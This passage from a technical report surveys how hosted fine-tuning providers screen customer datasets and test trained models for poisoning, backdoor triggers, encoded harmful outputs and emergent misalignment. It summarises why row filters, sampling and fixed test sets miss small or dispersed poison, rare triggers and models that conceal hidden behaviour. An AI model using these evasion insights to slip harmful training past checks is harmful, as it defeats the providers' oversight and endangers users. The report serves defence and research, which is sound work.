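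Fine-tuning data, like malware, can be disguised to pass inspection. The ten obedience rows of 2023 did their damage without containing any harmful text. But the effect of disguising a dataset is harder to predict. A malware author can replace each piece of a program with another that computes the same result, and so knows roughly what the disguised program will do, whereas an attacker has to train a model to find out whether a disguised dataset still works. Each attempt on a hosted service costs money and leaves a record with the provider, although the attacker can test the dataset on an open-weight model first.

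An unreadable dataset, like a disguised program, isn't proof of bad intent. An honest customer may upload machine logs or rows full of internal product codes. A provider that rejects whatever its screen can't interpret will turn such customers away.

### Hidden behaviour without a clock

Two of the classic ways malware evades a sandbox are mostly unavailable to a language model. The first is to wait until the testing is over, but a model has no clock of its own, runs only when someone sends it a prompt, and normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The second is to search the disk or network for signs of a sandbox, which a model without tools can't do.

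The model still receives the text of the prompt, which alone can carry a trigger. Test prompts might also differ from real customers' prompts in some consistent way, and training could make the model's behaviour depend on that difference. A sandbox for testing a model therefore needs realistic prompts more than it needs to resemble a real computer.

Küchler and colleagues could count the code that hadn't run. A provider can't measure a model's unseen behaviour that way, because in many designs every weight takes part in every reply, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. The general form of Küchler and colleagues' finding about time probably does apply to models: once a test has run for a while, more of the same adds little, and the provider would do better to vary the prompts.

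### Who owns the machine

Antivirus software on a customer's computer has to decide quickly, often while the suspicious program is already running. Kaya and colleagues point out that sending each file to a sandbox first would cause unacceptable delays. A provider of hosted fine-tuning has more time, since its customers already wait for training to finish. It can also test the model on the same machines and software that will later serve the customer. This should largely remove the part of Kaya and colleagues' gap that comes from differences between computers, but not the part that comes from different inputs.

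The provider can also reset the model after every test and repeat a prompt exactly. It can intervene in the model's internal states, as Guo and colleagues did. If a harmful model passes the tests, the provider can still withdraw it, unless the customer can download the weights.

### The jobs that inspection misses

The drop that Kaya and colleagues measured has another cause, which owning the machine doesn't remove. The cases left over from one check tend to be harder for the next. Suppose data inspection catches 80 of 100 harmful jobs, and sandbox testing would also catch 80 if it saw all 100. If their misses are unrelated, sandbox testing catches 16 of the 20 jobs that inspection missed, for a total of 96. If both miss the same 20, sandbox testing catches nothing new. The fall from 95% to about 60% in malware detection suggests that misses often overlap, though the figure for fine-tuning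 may differ. To find out what sandbox testing adds, a provider has to measure it on harmful jobs that have already passed data inspection.

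## How much does inspecting the data catch?

In published tests, data inspection works well on rows that are obviously harmful and on rows that all teach the same odd output, but poorly when the harm comes from how rows combine. Most of these tests count how many bad rows a method finds, but a provider has to accept or refuse a whole fine-tuning job.

### Scoring one row at a time

Row-by-row screening has three steps:

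1. A moderation classifier reads a row and gives it a score between 0 and 1 in each category of harmful content.
2. The provider compares each score with a threshold for that category, and flags the row if any score is too high.
3. After the last row, the provider counts the flagged rows and refuses the file if there are too many.

The limit in the last step is hard to set. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless rows, at random. A harmless file of 1,000 rows then contains five flagged rows on average, and over 99% of such files contain at least one. Refusing a file for a single flag would turn away almost every honest customer with a file of that size. A limit of 2% would let nearly all of them through, but it would also pass a file with ten harmful rows in a thousand. Egler and colleagues trained a model on data with 1% adversarial rows, and it still gave harmful answers.

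OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the accuracy of the company's free public classifier in each of 13 categories as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. If 50 of 1,000 texts give advice on committing crimes, and the classifier flags 60 texts, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1.

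| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Advice on illegal acts | 0.747 |
| Advice on illegal acts, with violence or weapons | 0.725 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 |
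| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

The classifier recognises sexual content best. It is noticeably weaker in the three categories that cover instructions for doing harm, which should matter most to a provider when a customer may be training a model to give such instructions.

These figures don't translate into a detection rate for fine-tuning jobs. AUPRC, like AUROC, covers every possible threshold. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the category's share of the test set, so rarer categories may look worse partly because they are rare. OpenAI doesn't give these shares. The tests also date from September 2024 and used public text collections, not customers' training files. OpenAI adds that models of this kind may be biased when a text mentions certain demographic groups, so a refugee charity's harmless file could be flagged more often.

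### More flags on the harmless file

Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier over the eight harmful datasets in their study, and it flagged no rows in most of them. The two datasets with the most flags both contained rows from HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset that Nvidia published for training helpful models. The classifier flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer's rows, including a reflection on why people fear death. In the dataset with 1% adversarial rows, none of the rows it flagged were adversarial.

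No limit on flagged rows would work for these datasets, because any limit loose enough to accept HelpSteer would also accept most of the harmful datasets.

The researchers chose attacks that get past content filters, so we can't infer from their result what share of real harmful jobs a classifier would stop. An adversary who uploads plain instructions for making malware is much easier to catch. But Egler and colleagues describe a problem that better classifiers won't solve. A dataset can be harmful even though every row in it is harmless on its own, so a classifier can judge every row correctly and still let the dataset through.

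This can also happen without an attacker. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on rows that each showed behaviour appropriate to its context. The models then carried that behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. In tests about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. In tests about privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The tests specifically targeted this carry-over, so an average customer's data would probably do less damage.

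### Reading a sample

A person or a language model can notice things that a moderation classifier has no category for, but reading takes longer, so providers may be tempted to read only a sample. If a share $p$ of the rows is bad and the reader picks $n$ rows at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad row is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the rows in a file are bad, a random sample of 20 rows contains at least one bad row with probability $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A sample of 300 raises this to about 95%. The size of the file hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 300 rows work about as well for a file of ten million rows as for one of ten thousand. If only 0.1% of rows are bad, however, reaching 95% takes a sample of about 3,000.

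Twenty rows is a realistic number for an audit to inspect. The auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues opened one row at a time, and a typical audit lasted around 20 turns, some of which it spent questioning the models. As expected, it had trouble finding adversarial rows that made up 1% of the data, because it inspected so few rows.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises a bad row on sight. If the reader recognises only half of them, the chance of spotting at least one in 300 rows drops from 95% to about 78%. If no row looks bad on its own, a larger sample helps only by giving the reader more chances to notice a pattern.

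### Summarising the whole file

Dataset-level screening looks for patterns across many rows. The simplest version gives the whole file to a language model in pieces. Egler and colleagues split each dataset into chunks of 100 rows and had Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, read each chunk. A second pass condensed the results into an overview for the auditing agent. The first pass was mainly a search for suspicious rows, which Haiku was told to copy out in full so that the agent could use them when questioning the trained model.

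Reading the data in two passes let the agent find the adversarial 1% that it had otherwise missed. For an agent that could also read single rows and query the models, it raised the detection rate across all the attacks from 20.3% to 43.7%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The agent could still miss a pattern that only becomes visible across more than 100 rows, because the second pass uses only what the first pass reported.

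Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from a dataset, before any training, which of 16 faults a model would develop. The faults included flattery, deception and compliance with dangerous requests. To check the predictions, they fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per fault before and after training. They counted a fault as new if the model chose the bad answer significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than the drift seen after harmless training.

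Asking a strong model for a forecast didn't work well. Given 100 rows of the dataset and a description of the target model, 17 leading models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, accuracy was 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Fable 5.

The researchers did better by splitting the task up:

1. An auditor model searches and samples the dataset, typically reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they are.
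2. A second model reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each fault. The highest of the 16 scores serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the dataset is.
3. A simple statistical model combines these two scores with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. The test covered only nine datasets, none of them in the forecaster's training data, and all the models tested were stronger than those in the training data.

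Some of that performance comes from knowing which faults are common, since a version that never looked at the dataset still reached 0.736. But a provider wants to know which of many datasets will cause a given fault, and reading the data raised the AUROC on that question from 0.700 to 0.800.

An accuracy of 69.7% is far too low for rejecting jobs automatically. If the error rate were the same for harmful and harmless jobs, the forecaster would catch about 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 30% of the harmless ones. With 100 harmful jobs among 10,000, that would mean about 70 correct flags and 3,000 false alarms. The forecaster is more useful for choosing which jobs to examine more closely.

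Its output also helped a language model pick out individual bad rows. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless rows with 250 rows of flattering business advice and 250 rows of deliberately poor coding help. On its own, the model found only 2% of the poor coding rows. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and adding the forecast of what the whole dataset seems to teach raised it to 21%.

The researchers then used the forecasts to clean UltraChat, a public collection of conversations that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, and removed 24.4% of 1,000 rows. Models trained on the rest gave slightly fewer bad answers, but the difference was tiny on three of the four models, and for GPT-4.1 removing the same number of rows at random worked better. Ordinary data may contain little for such a filter to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the rows with flattering advice, filtering cut the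 added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

### Comparing rows inside the model

A provider can also run the base model over the dataset and examine its internal states. This is still data inspection, since nobody has trained the model on the customer's data yet. The method in Li, Li and colleagues (2025), *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, known as LARF, starts with a set of harmful requests, each paired with one reply that complies and one that refuses. It first finds the layer of the model that most affects refusals, by slightly strengthening and weakening each layer in turn and counting how often the model refuses. It then records the average internal state $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the compliant examples and $r_{\text{safe}}$ for the refusals. A training row with internal state $r$ gets the score

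$$\text{sim}(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \text{sim}(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two states point in the same direction. A high score means that the model processes the row more like compliance with a harmful request than like a refusal, whatever the row is about.

*DataShield* uses a related score. It computes the average difference between the model's states when complying and when refusing, then measures how far the customer's desired reply would move the model in that direction.

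Both methods address the accidental damage that harmless data can do to safeguards. To compare them, the *DataShield* researchers drew 10,000 rows each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the worst scores and trained on the rest. This is how often the models then gave harmful replies on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests:

| Model and dataset | Before training | All rows | After LARF | After DataShield |
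|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

(The table leaves out Qwen2.5 with Dolly, because two sets of its published figures are identical to figures for Llama 3, which looks like a copying error.)

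Filtering helped every time, but it brought only one of the five models close to its original safety level. Models fine-tuned on the filtered Dolly data still gave harmful replies to about half of the requests or more. The examples that weaken safety seem to be spread over much of the dataset, so many remain after the worst fifth is removed. A customer might also object to losing a fifth of a dataset that contains nothing wrong.

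The same researchers tested Llama Guard, a moderation classifier, as a way of ranking rows. They trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly rows that each method considered most dangerous, and separately on the 1,000 it considered safest:

| Ranking method | Harmful replies after the "most dangerous" rows | Harmful replies after the "safest" rows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 82.50% | 66.75% |
| DataShield | 91.00% | 2.00% |

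Fine-tuning on a thousand random rows gave 37.00%. Llama Guard therefore does detect some dangerous rows, contrary to what people sometimes claim about such filters. But the rows it rated safest did more damage than random ones, so a low score from a moderation classifier is weak evidence that a row is safe to train on.

LARF and DataShield rank the rows in a dataset, but the ranking doesn't show whether the job as a whole is harmful, because even a harmless dataset has a worst 20%. To use the ranking to judge a job, a provider would have to learn from many past jobs what scores are normal.

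### Outliers and gradients

Other methods look for rows that plant a trigger. They rely on the bad rows sharing something that sets them apart from the rest of the file. Clustering methods group similar rows and treat one group as suspicious. CUBE clusters rows by the model's internal states, and GraCeFul clusters them by their gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make each row's desired reply more likely.

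Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each gradient by itself instead of grouping them. Mathematically, a gradient matrix splits into separate directions of change, each with a strength $\sigma_j$. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest and calculates how evenly the change is spread over them:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}$$

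$H$ is close to 0 if nearly all the change lies in one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. According to Zhao and colleagues, a row that plants a trigger has to train the model on both the ordinary task and the hidden behaviour, which spreads the change across more directions and raises the score. When the scores form two peaks, GradSentry sets its threshold at the lowest point between them.

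The researchers tested all three methods on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% bad rows. They published recall and F1 scores, from which one can work out the share of harmless rows that each method wrongly flagged:

| Method | Bad rows caught | Harmless rows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98% to 100% | 9% to 48% |
| GraCeFul | 89% to 100% | none |
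| GradSentry | 100% | 0.02% to 10% |

GraCeFul looks like the best choice for a provider worried about false alarms, but the clustering methods did much worse when the share of bad rows was very small or above half, because the bad rows were then either too few to find as a group or the majority. GradSentry caught every bad row at all shares from 1% to 90%.

These are the best results for any data inspection method in this section, but the test was fairly easy. Every bad row taught the model to end its answer with the same invitation to click a link. A language model reading a few dozen rows would probably notice the pattern too. An adversary who wants general help with crimes doesn't need such uniform output.

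The results also come from files that contain bad rows, but most customers' files contain none. When the distribution of scores has no second hump, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold instead. If it can flag 10% of the harmless rows in one dataset and almost none in another, a provider can't tell from the number of flags alone whether a new file contains 1% bad rows.

Filters for other kinds of data have the same difficulty. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for multimodal training data and tests it on 19 poisoned collections. On average, the filter caught 98.4% of the bad examples and flagged 5.4% of the clean ones, while the best competing filter caught 46.9% of the bad examples and flagged 23.0% of the clean ones. At a 5.4% rate, a clean file of 1,000 examples would still have about 54 flagged. Such a filter is good for cleaning a collection that someone already suspects, but a provider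 would need another rule to decide which files to suspect.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Influence methods work backwards from a bad answer to the training rows that probably caused it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues hid 250 harmful rows among 5,000, trained three models on the mixture, and collected harmful answers from them. For each answer and each training row, their method combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient at the start of the reply. It then ranks the training rows by how similar this combination is to the bad answer's.

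Between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 rows that the new method ranked highest were harmful. The figure was between 24% and 29% for the best older method, and random guessing would give 5%. When the bad rows planted a trigger instead, the new method found at least 99.7% of them, while most older methods did little better than chance.

A provider can't use this as a first check, because it requires a trained model and an example of that model misbehaving. After a sandbox test or a complaint, though, an honest customer could use it to find and delete harmful rows in their file, and a reviewer could use it to see whether those rows look accidental.

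### Why the share of bad rows misleads

A small share of bad rows can do more harm than a large one, which undermines limits such as "refuse the file if more than 2% of its rows fail". Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 rows meant to teach it, indirectly, to answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. The rows had no such effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean rows of a similar kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

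Both files contained the same bad rows, which had no effect when they made up the whole file but a 72% effect when they made up less than 5% of it.

The effect was smaller with a harmful trait. Training on bad rows alone produced misaligned answers to 6.7% of trigger prompts, compared with 4.3% before training. Training on a file of the same size with 20% bad rows produced them on 15.7%, and the model behaved normally on other prompts. In the experiments that kept file size fixed, the effect was generally strongest at an intermediate share of bad rows and weak or absent when the share was very low or very high.

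Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean rows help training link the unwanted trait to the trigger. If every row contains both the trigger and the ordinary task, training can link the trait to either. Clean rows show the task without the trait, so the trigger becomes the better predictor of the trait.

Adding clean data doesn't always make bad rows more dangerous. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a trigger regardless of the amount of clean data. They also cite studies in which clean data weakened the effect. Their own experiments used small models and artificial datasets, mostly with LoRA, and one of the models learned the German trait from bad rows alone when there were enough of them. But if the same bad rows can become more dangerous, less dangerous or neither as the file grows, their share of the file is a poor guide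 to the risk.

Counting bad rows instead of calculating their share would avoid part of the problem, but a filter can still wrongly flag many rows in a large file. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would flag 500 rows in a clean file of 100,000, twice the number of poisoned documents that were enough in the work by Souly and colleagues.

The finding also means that a provider investigating a suspicious file has to train on the complete file and test the model that the customer would receive. In the German experiment, training on just the flagged rows would have revealed nothing.

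## How much does running the trained model in a sandbox catch?

A sandbox test with a fixed list of harmful questions catches models that have openly lost their safeguards. It misses harmful behaviour that those questions don't trigger, and the provider often has to check the customer's data to find questions that would. Newer methods search for hidden behaviour, but nobody has yet shown that they work on the largest hosted models with few false alarms.

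### The basic test

The provider does the following:

1. It trains the model on the customer's complete file, with the customer's settings, and keeps the result where the customer can't use it.
2. It puts a fixed set of harmful requests to the trained model and to the base model.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores each reply for harm.
4. If the trained model's share of harmful replies is too high, or has risen too far above the base model's, the provider blocks the release.

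The test needn't take long. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of an OpenAI job in which training took 42 minutes and the safety evaluation another 13.

The test works against straightforward attacks. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several OpenAI models on 5,000 rows, at most 2% of which were helpful answers to harmful requests. OpenAI tested the resulting GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models after training and disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such test and were moderately harmful after fine-tuning. When the bad rows instead taught hostility to a politician, OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini but released a GPT-4o model that had learned a significant political bias.

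Harmless data can also cause enough accidental damage for a fixed list to catch. Guo and colleagues started from two specially aligned versions of Llama 3 that gave no harmful replies. After training on a hundred ordinary Alpaca rows, they gave harmful replies to 85.7% and 59.6% of requests. The test is therefore still needed when the base model scores perfectly. Customers probably wouldn't notice the damage, because other skills the researchers had taught the models declined much less.

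The basic test does far worse on attacks that researchers picked for being hard to detect. Egler and colleagues tested a version of their auditing agent that could only run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it flagged the eight harmful models in only 19.4% of audits. Several of these models looked fairly safe when asked plain questions and gave harmful answers only to prompts that matched their training.

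### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to any of the 330 requests. If it would answer a share $q$ of such requests harmfully, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in $n$ independent requests is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 330 requests this is about 0.9%, so the provider can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a hundred requests of that kind.

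The bound is looser for any single category. The 330 requests cover 11 categories, with about 30 in each, so 30 clean replies about malware show only that the failure rate for malware is probably below 10%. Fraser and colleagues used a different set, with 440 requests in 44 categories. Ten requests per category give a bound of about 26%, so a set that covers many categories can leave each one almost untested.

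The test puts no bound on how often the model misbehaves in response to a trigger that the requests don't include. If the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and none of the 330 requests contains it, the test will find no misbehavior whether the model is harmless or complies every time someone uses the phrase. Another 3,000 requests of the same kind would tighten the bound for ordinary prompts to about 0.09% but would still not test the trigger.

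A list of harmful requests also tests only whether the model will help with them, but some models misbehave without being asked. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. To measure it, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, wrote 240 neutral sentence openings for models to complete. One opening was about what the speaker would do after being betrayed by someone they trusted. When the model had been trained on secure code, it wrote that the speaker ended the friendship. When the same model had been trained on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker threatened the person with a gun. To catch this, a provider has to include harmless prompts in its test.

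### Shaping the questions to the data

The customer's file often contains clues to the questions that would expose a hidden behaviour. Tailored probing means testing the trained model with prompts shaped by what its training data contains. Egler and colleagues, who call it "attack-specific elicitation", gave their auditing agent a version of the 330-request test that it could adapt in three ways:

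- It could add a system message, for instance one that recurs in the training data.
- It could change every request in the same way, such as by inserting a suspected trigger or putting the request into an encoding that the data teaches.
- It could convert the replies back into plain text before the judge read them.

Suppose a customer uploads support conversations, and a tenth of them open with an odd product code. A tester notices that the replies after the code are unusually obedient, and puts the code in front of all 330 requests. If harmful replies rise from none to half, and the base model still refuses the same prompts, the customer's training has probably made the code a trigger. If nothing changes, the tester can rule out the code and test another suspicion.

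Egler and colleagues found that their agent could work out some encodings just from reading training examples. It then used the encoding to question the base model and the trained model. The base model gave confused replies, while the trained model gave harmful ones that the agent could decode. Adding tailored probing raised the detection rate at low false-alarm rates, though the agent still missed many harmful fine-tuning jobs.

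Like data inspection, the method depends on someone noticing the right feature in the data. If the bad rows are rare, the tester may never open one and so won't know what to add to the requests. A trigger that is a topic or a situation is harder to spot than an odd string of characters, and Egler and colleagues expect their agent to miss some triggers of this kind.

Persistent questioning can also find faults in harmless jobs. In Egler and colleagues' study, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Another model was trained on insecure code written for teaching, which the agent could reasonably see as a source of exploits. The agent often gave high risk scores to harmless jobs like these. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave, so a provider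 can't treat every harmful reply as proof of an attack. Testing the base model with the same prompts and the same persistence would remove some of these false alarms.

### How much the score moves by chance

Even a well-chosen set of questions gives a noisy score. Fraser and colleagues measured the noise by fine-tuning two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on about 14,600 rows each of Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated every run with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after each of five epochs. With some extra runs on rewritten data, this produced 150 checkpoints.

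They tested the checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it sometimes picks others. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Both models would fail any sensible threshold. But if scores near the threshold vary as much, one job could pass and another fail with the same data and settings.

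The higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Since customers can usually set the temperature, Fraser and colleagues recommend testing a model at all the settings its users can choose.

The score changed even when the researchers retested the same model at the same temperature, and it generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded a user who wanted something cruel to say to Asian students, but wrote a xenophobic rant when given the same prompt again. Asking each question several times helps catch harmful answers that appear only some of the time. If a model answers a particular request harmfully 20% of the time, one attempt misses it 80% of the time, but ten attempts all miss it only about 11% of the time.

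Despite this noise, every Llama and Mistral model trained on the original answers in Alpaca or Dolly became substantially more harmful than its base model. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than when they trained it on the original answers. They concluded that the new content, rather than the mechanics of training, caused most of the harm.

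Judges also introduce errors. The judge in this study had agreed well with human annotators in earlier tests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). But it only decided whether the model had fulfilled the request. Asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, a tuned Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy and a tuned Mistral model produced a list of obscenities, and the judge counted both as failures. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite problem. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, but its replies included a death threat, which the base model had never produced. A provider that looked only at the share of failures would have missed the threat.

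### Training a smaller model first

A provider could first train a small model on the customer's file and test that, to avoid paying to train the full model for a job it will refuse. This works only if the small model picks up the same behaviour as the large one.

The best evidence that a small model might stand in for a larger one comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models of different sizes from scratch on ten datasets and measured each model's loss (how badly it predicted a text) on six test collections. The ranking of the datasets by loss was similar for models with 57 million parameters (weights) and models with 760 million, though training the smaller ones took 175 times less computing power. The smallest models, which took 370 times less, were poor guides to the larger models' results on two of the six collections.

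The small models' losses tracked the large models' losses even on tests where the small models did no better than random guessing. A provider with a stand-in might therefore learn more from the probability the stand-in assigns to harmful replies than from the replies it writes. But this study was about training from scratch, where the models have no safeguards to lose, and its largest models were tiny by current standards.

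Bowen and colleagues trained 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data with a small share of harmful rows. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, so testing a small model in place of a large one would understate the risk. The Gemma 2 family was a likely exception, with the smaller models learning faster.

Emergent misalignment depends even more on size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, with 671 and 235 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with only one seed, and the remaining seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, never did. A provider that tested one of those seven in place of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have released a badly misaligned model.

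A provider that shortens the stand-in's training to save money could also stop before broader misbehaviour appears. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding by step 8 of 40 but still behaved normally elsewhere. Its behaviour deteriorated sharply after that.

If the fine-tuning data is encoded, a small stand-in model may also be unable to learn the encoding, in which case it looks safe only because it isn't capable enough. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 learned to give harmful answers in an encoding that GPT-3.5 failed to learn.

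The stand-in's model family can also matter. In *subliminal learning*, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that text. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it doesn't require the same starting weights, size or architecture. A stand-in from another family could therefore miss such a trait, but won't always.

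Stand-ins can cause false alarms too. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on harmless data, only the smallest became less safe on average. A bad result from a stand-in is a good reason to look at a job more closely, perhaps before paying for the full training, but the real model still needs testing even if the stand-in does well.

### Tests that don't rely on the right question

Other methods try to find hidden behaviour without knowing which question would trigger it. Two of them use a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a text. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the hidden states of the base model and the trained model, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of harmful requests in the hidden states. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues,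 2026) trains models to describe their own behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares the outputs of the base and trained models, and also tests whether hidden states would work better.

| Method | What the tester needs | Largest model tested (parameters) | False alarms on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY (Parekh) | hidden states of both models; examples of harmless fine-tuning | 2 billion | below 2.5% by design |
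| Introspection adapters (Shenoy and colleagues) | the trained model's weights; hundreds of models with known behaviours | 70 billion | "high", with no rate for harmless models |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | replies and word probabilities from both models | 14 billion | 1 of 30 models in the main test |
| Activation probes (Youstra and colleagues) | the trained model's hidden states; labelled prompts | 70 billion | no rate for whole models |

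A provider holds both models, so it has all the access these methods need. But customers can fine-tune models much larger than 70 billion parameters, including some with more than a trillion.

### CANARY: comparing hidden states

Parekh's method takes 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the field that the customer's data covers, with no labels to mark anything as harmful. It runs each prompt $x$ through both models and records the hidden state at the last token, in a layer near the middle. The score is based on the difference between the two states, $\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$:

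$$S(x) = \lVert \text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))) \rVert^2$$

Enc and Dec are the two halves of a sparse autoencoder, a small network. Enc rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features, and Dec turns those features back into a hidden state. The mask removes features that mostly reflect writing style, such as punctuation and formatting. The score is the squared size of what remains, which is meant to be the change in meaning. Parekh averages the score over all the prompts and compares the result with the average after harmless fine-tuning.

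In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. CANARY separated these models from ones trained on harmless data with an AUROC of 1.000 at every percentage. A method based on the models' written output detected nothing until 7.5% of the data was harmful. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text didn't raise the CANARY score, which suggests that CANARY detects something more specific than any change to the model.

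The AUROC was lower, about 0.82, on SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, because scores varied much more after harmless training. On the Qwen model it fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained a very small adapter with LoRA, a method hosted services often use. Parekh argues that such a small adapter also limits how much lasting harm an attacker can teach. That may be true, but Bowen and colleagues taught models harmful behaviour with adapters that were only somewhat larger.

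The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. Parekh sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of harmlessly trained models, and if those scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them exceed it. Real customers' jobs differ in subject, length and settings, so their scores could vary much more than those in the experiment, just as GradSentry's false alarms varied from one dataset to another. A provider would have to set CANARY's threshold using its own customers' jobs.

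CANARY could also help a tester choose prompts. The highest-scoring prompts drew harmful replies 97% of the time, compared with 23% for prompts in the middle of the ranking. But the harmful rows in the main experiment were bad advice with no trigger, so it is unclear whether CANARY would detect a behaviour that stays dormant on ordinary prompts.

### Introspection adapters: asking the model about itself

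A model that has learned a hidden behaviour usually won't describe it when someone asks. Shenoy and colleagues try to change that with an add-on:

1. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making errors only when asked to fix spelling.
2. They train a single LoRA adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour correctly. A second round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.
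3. They attach the adapter to a model they haven't seen before, and ask whether it has any unusual tendencies.

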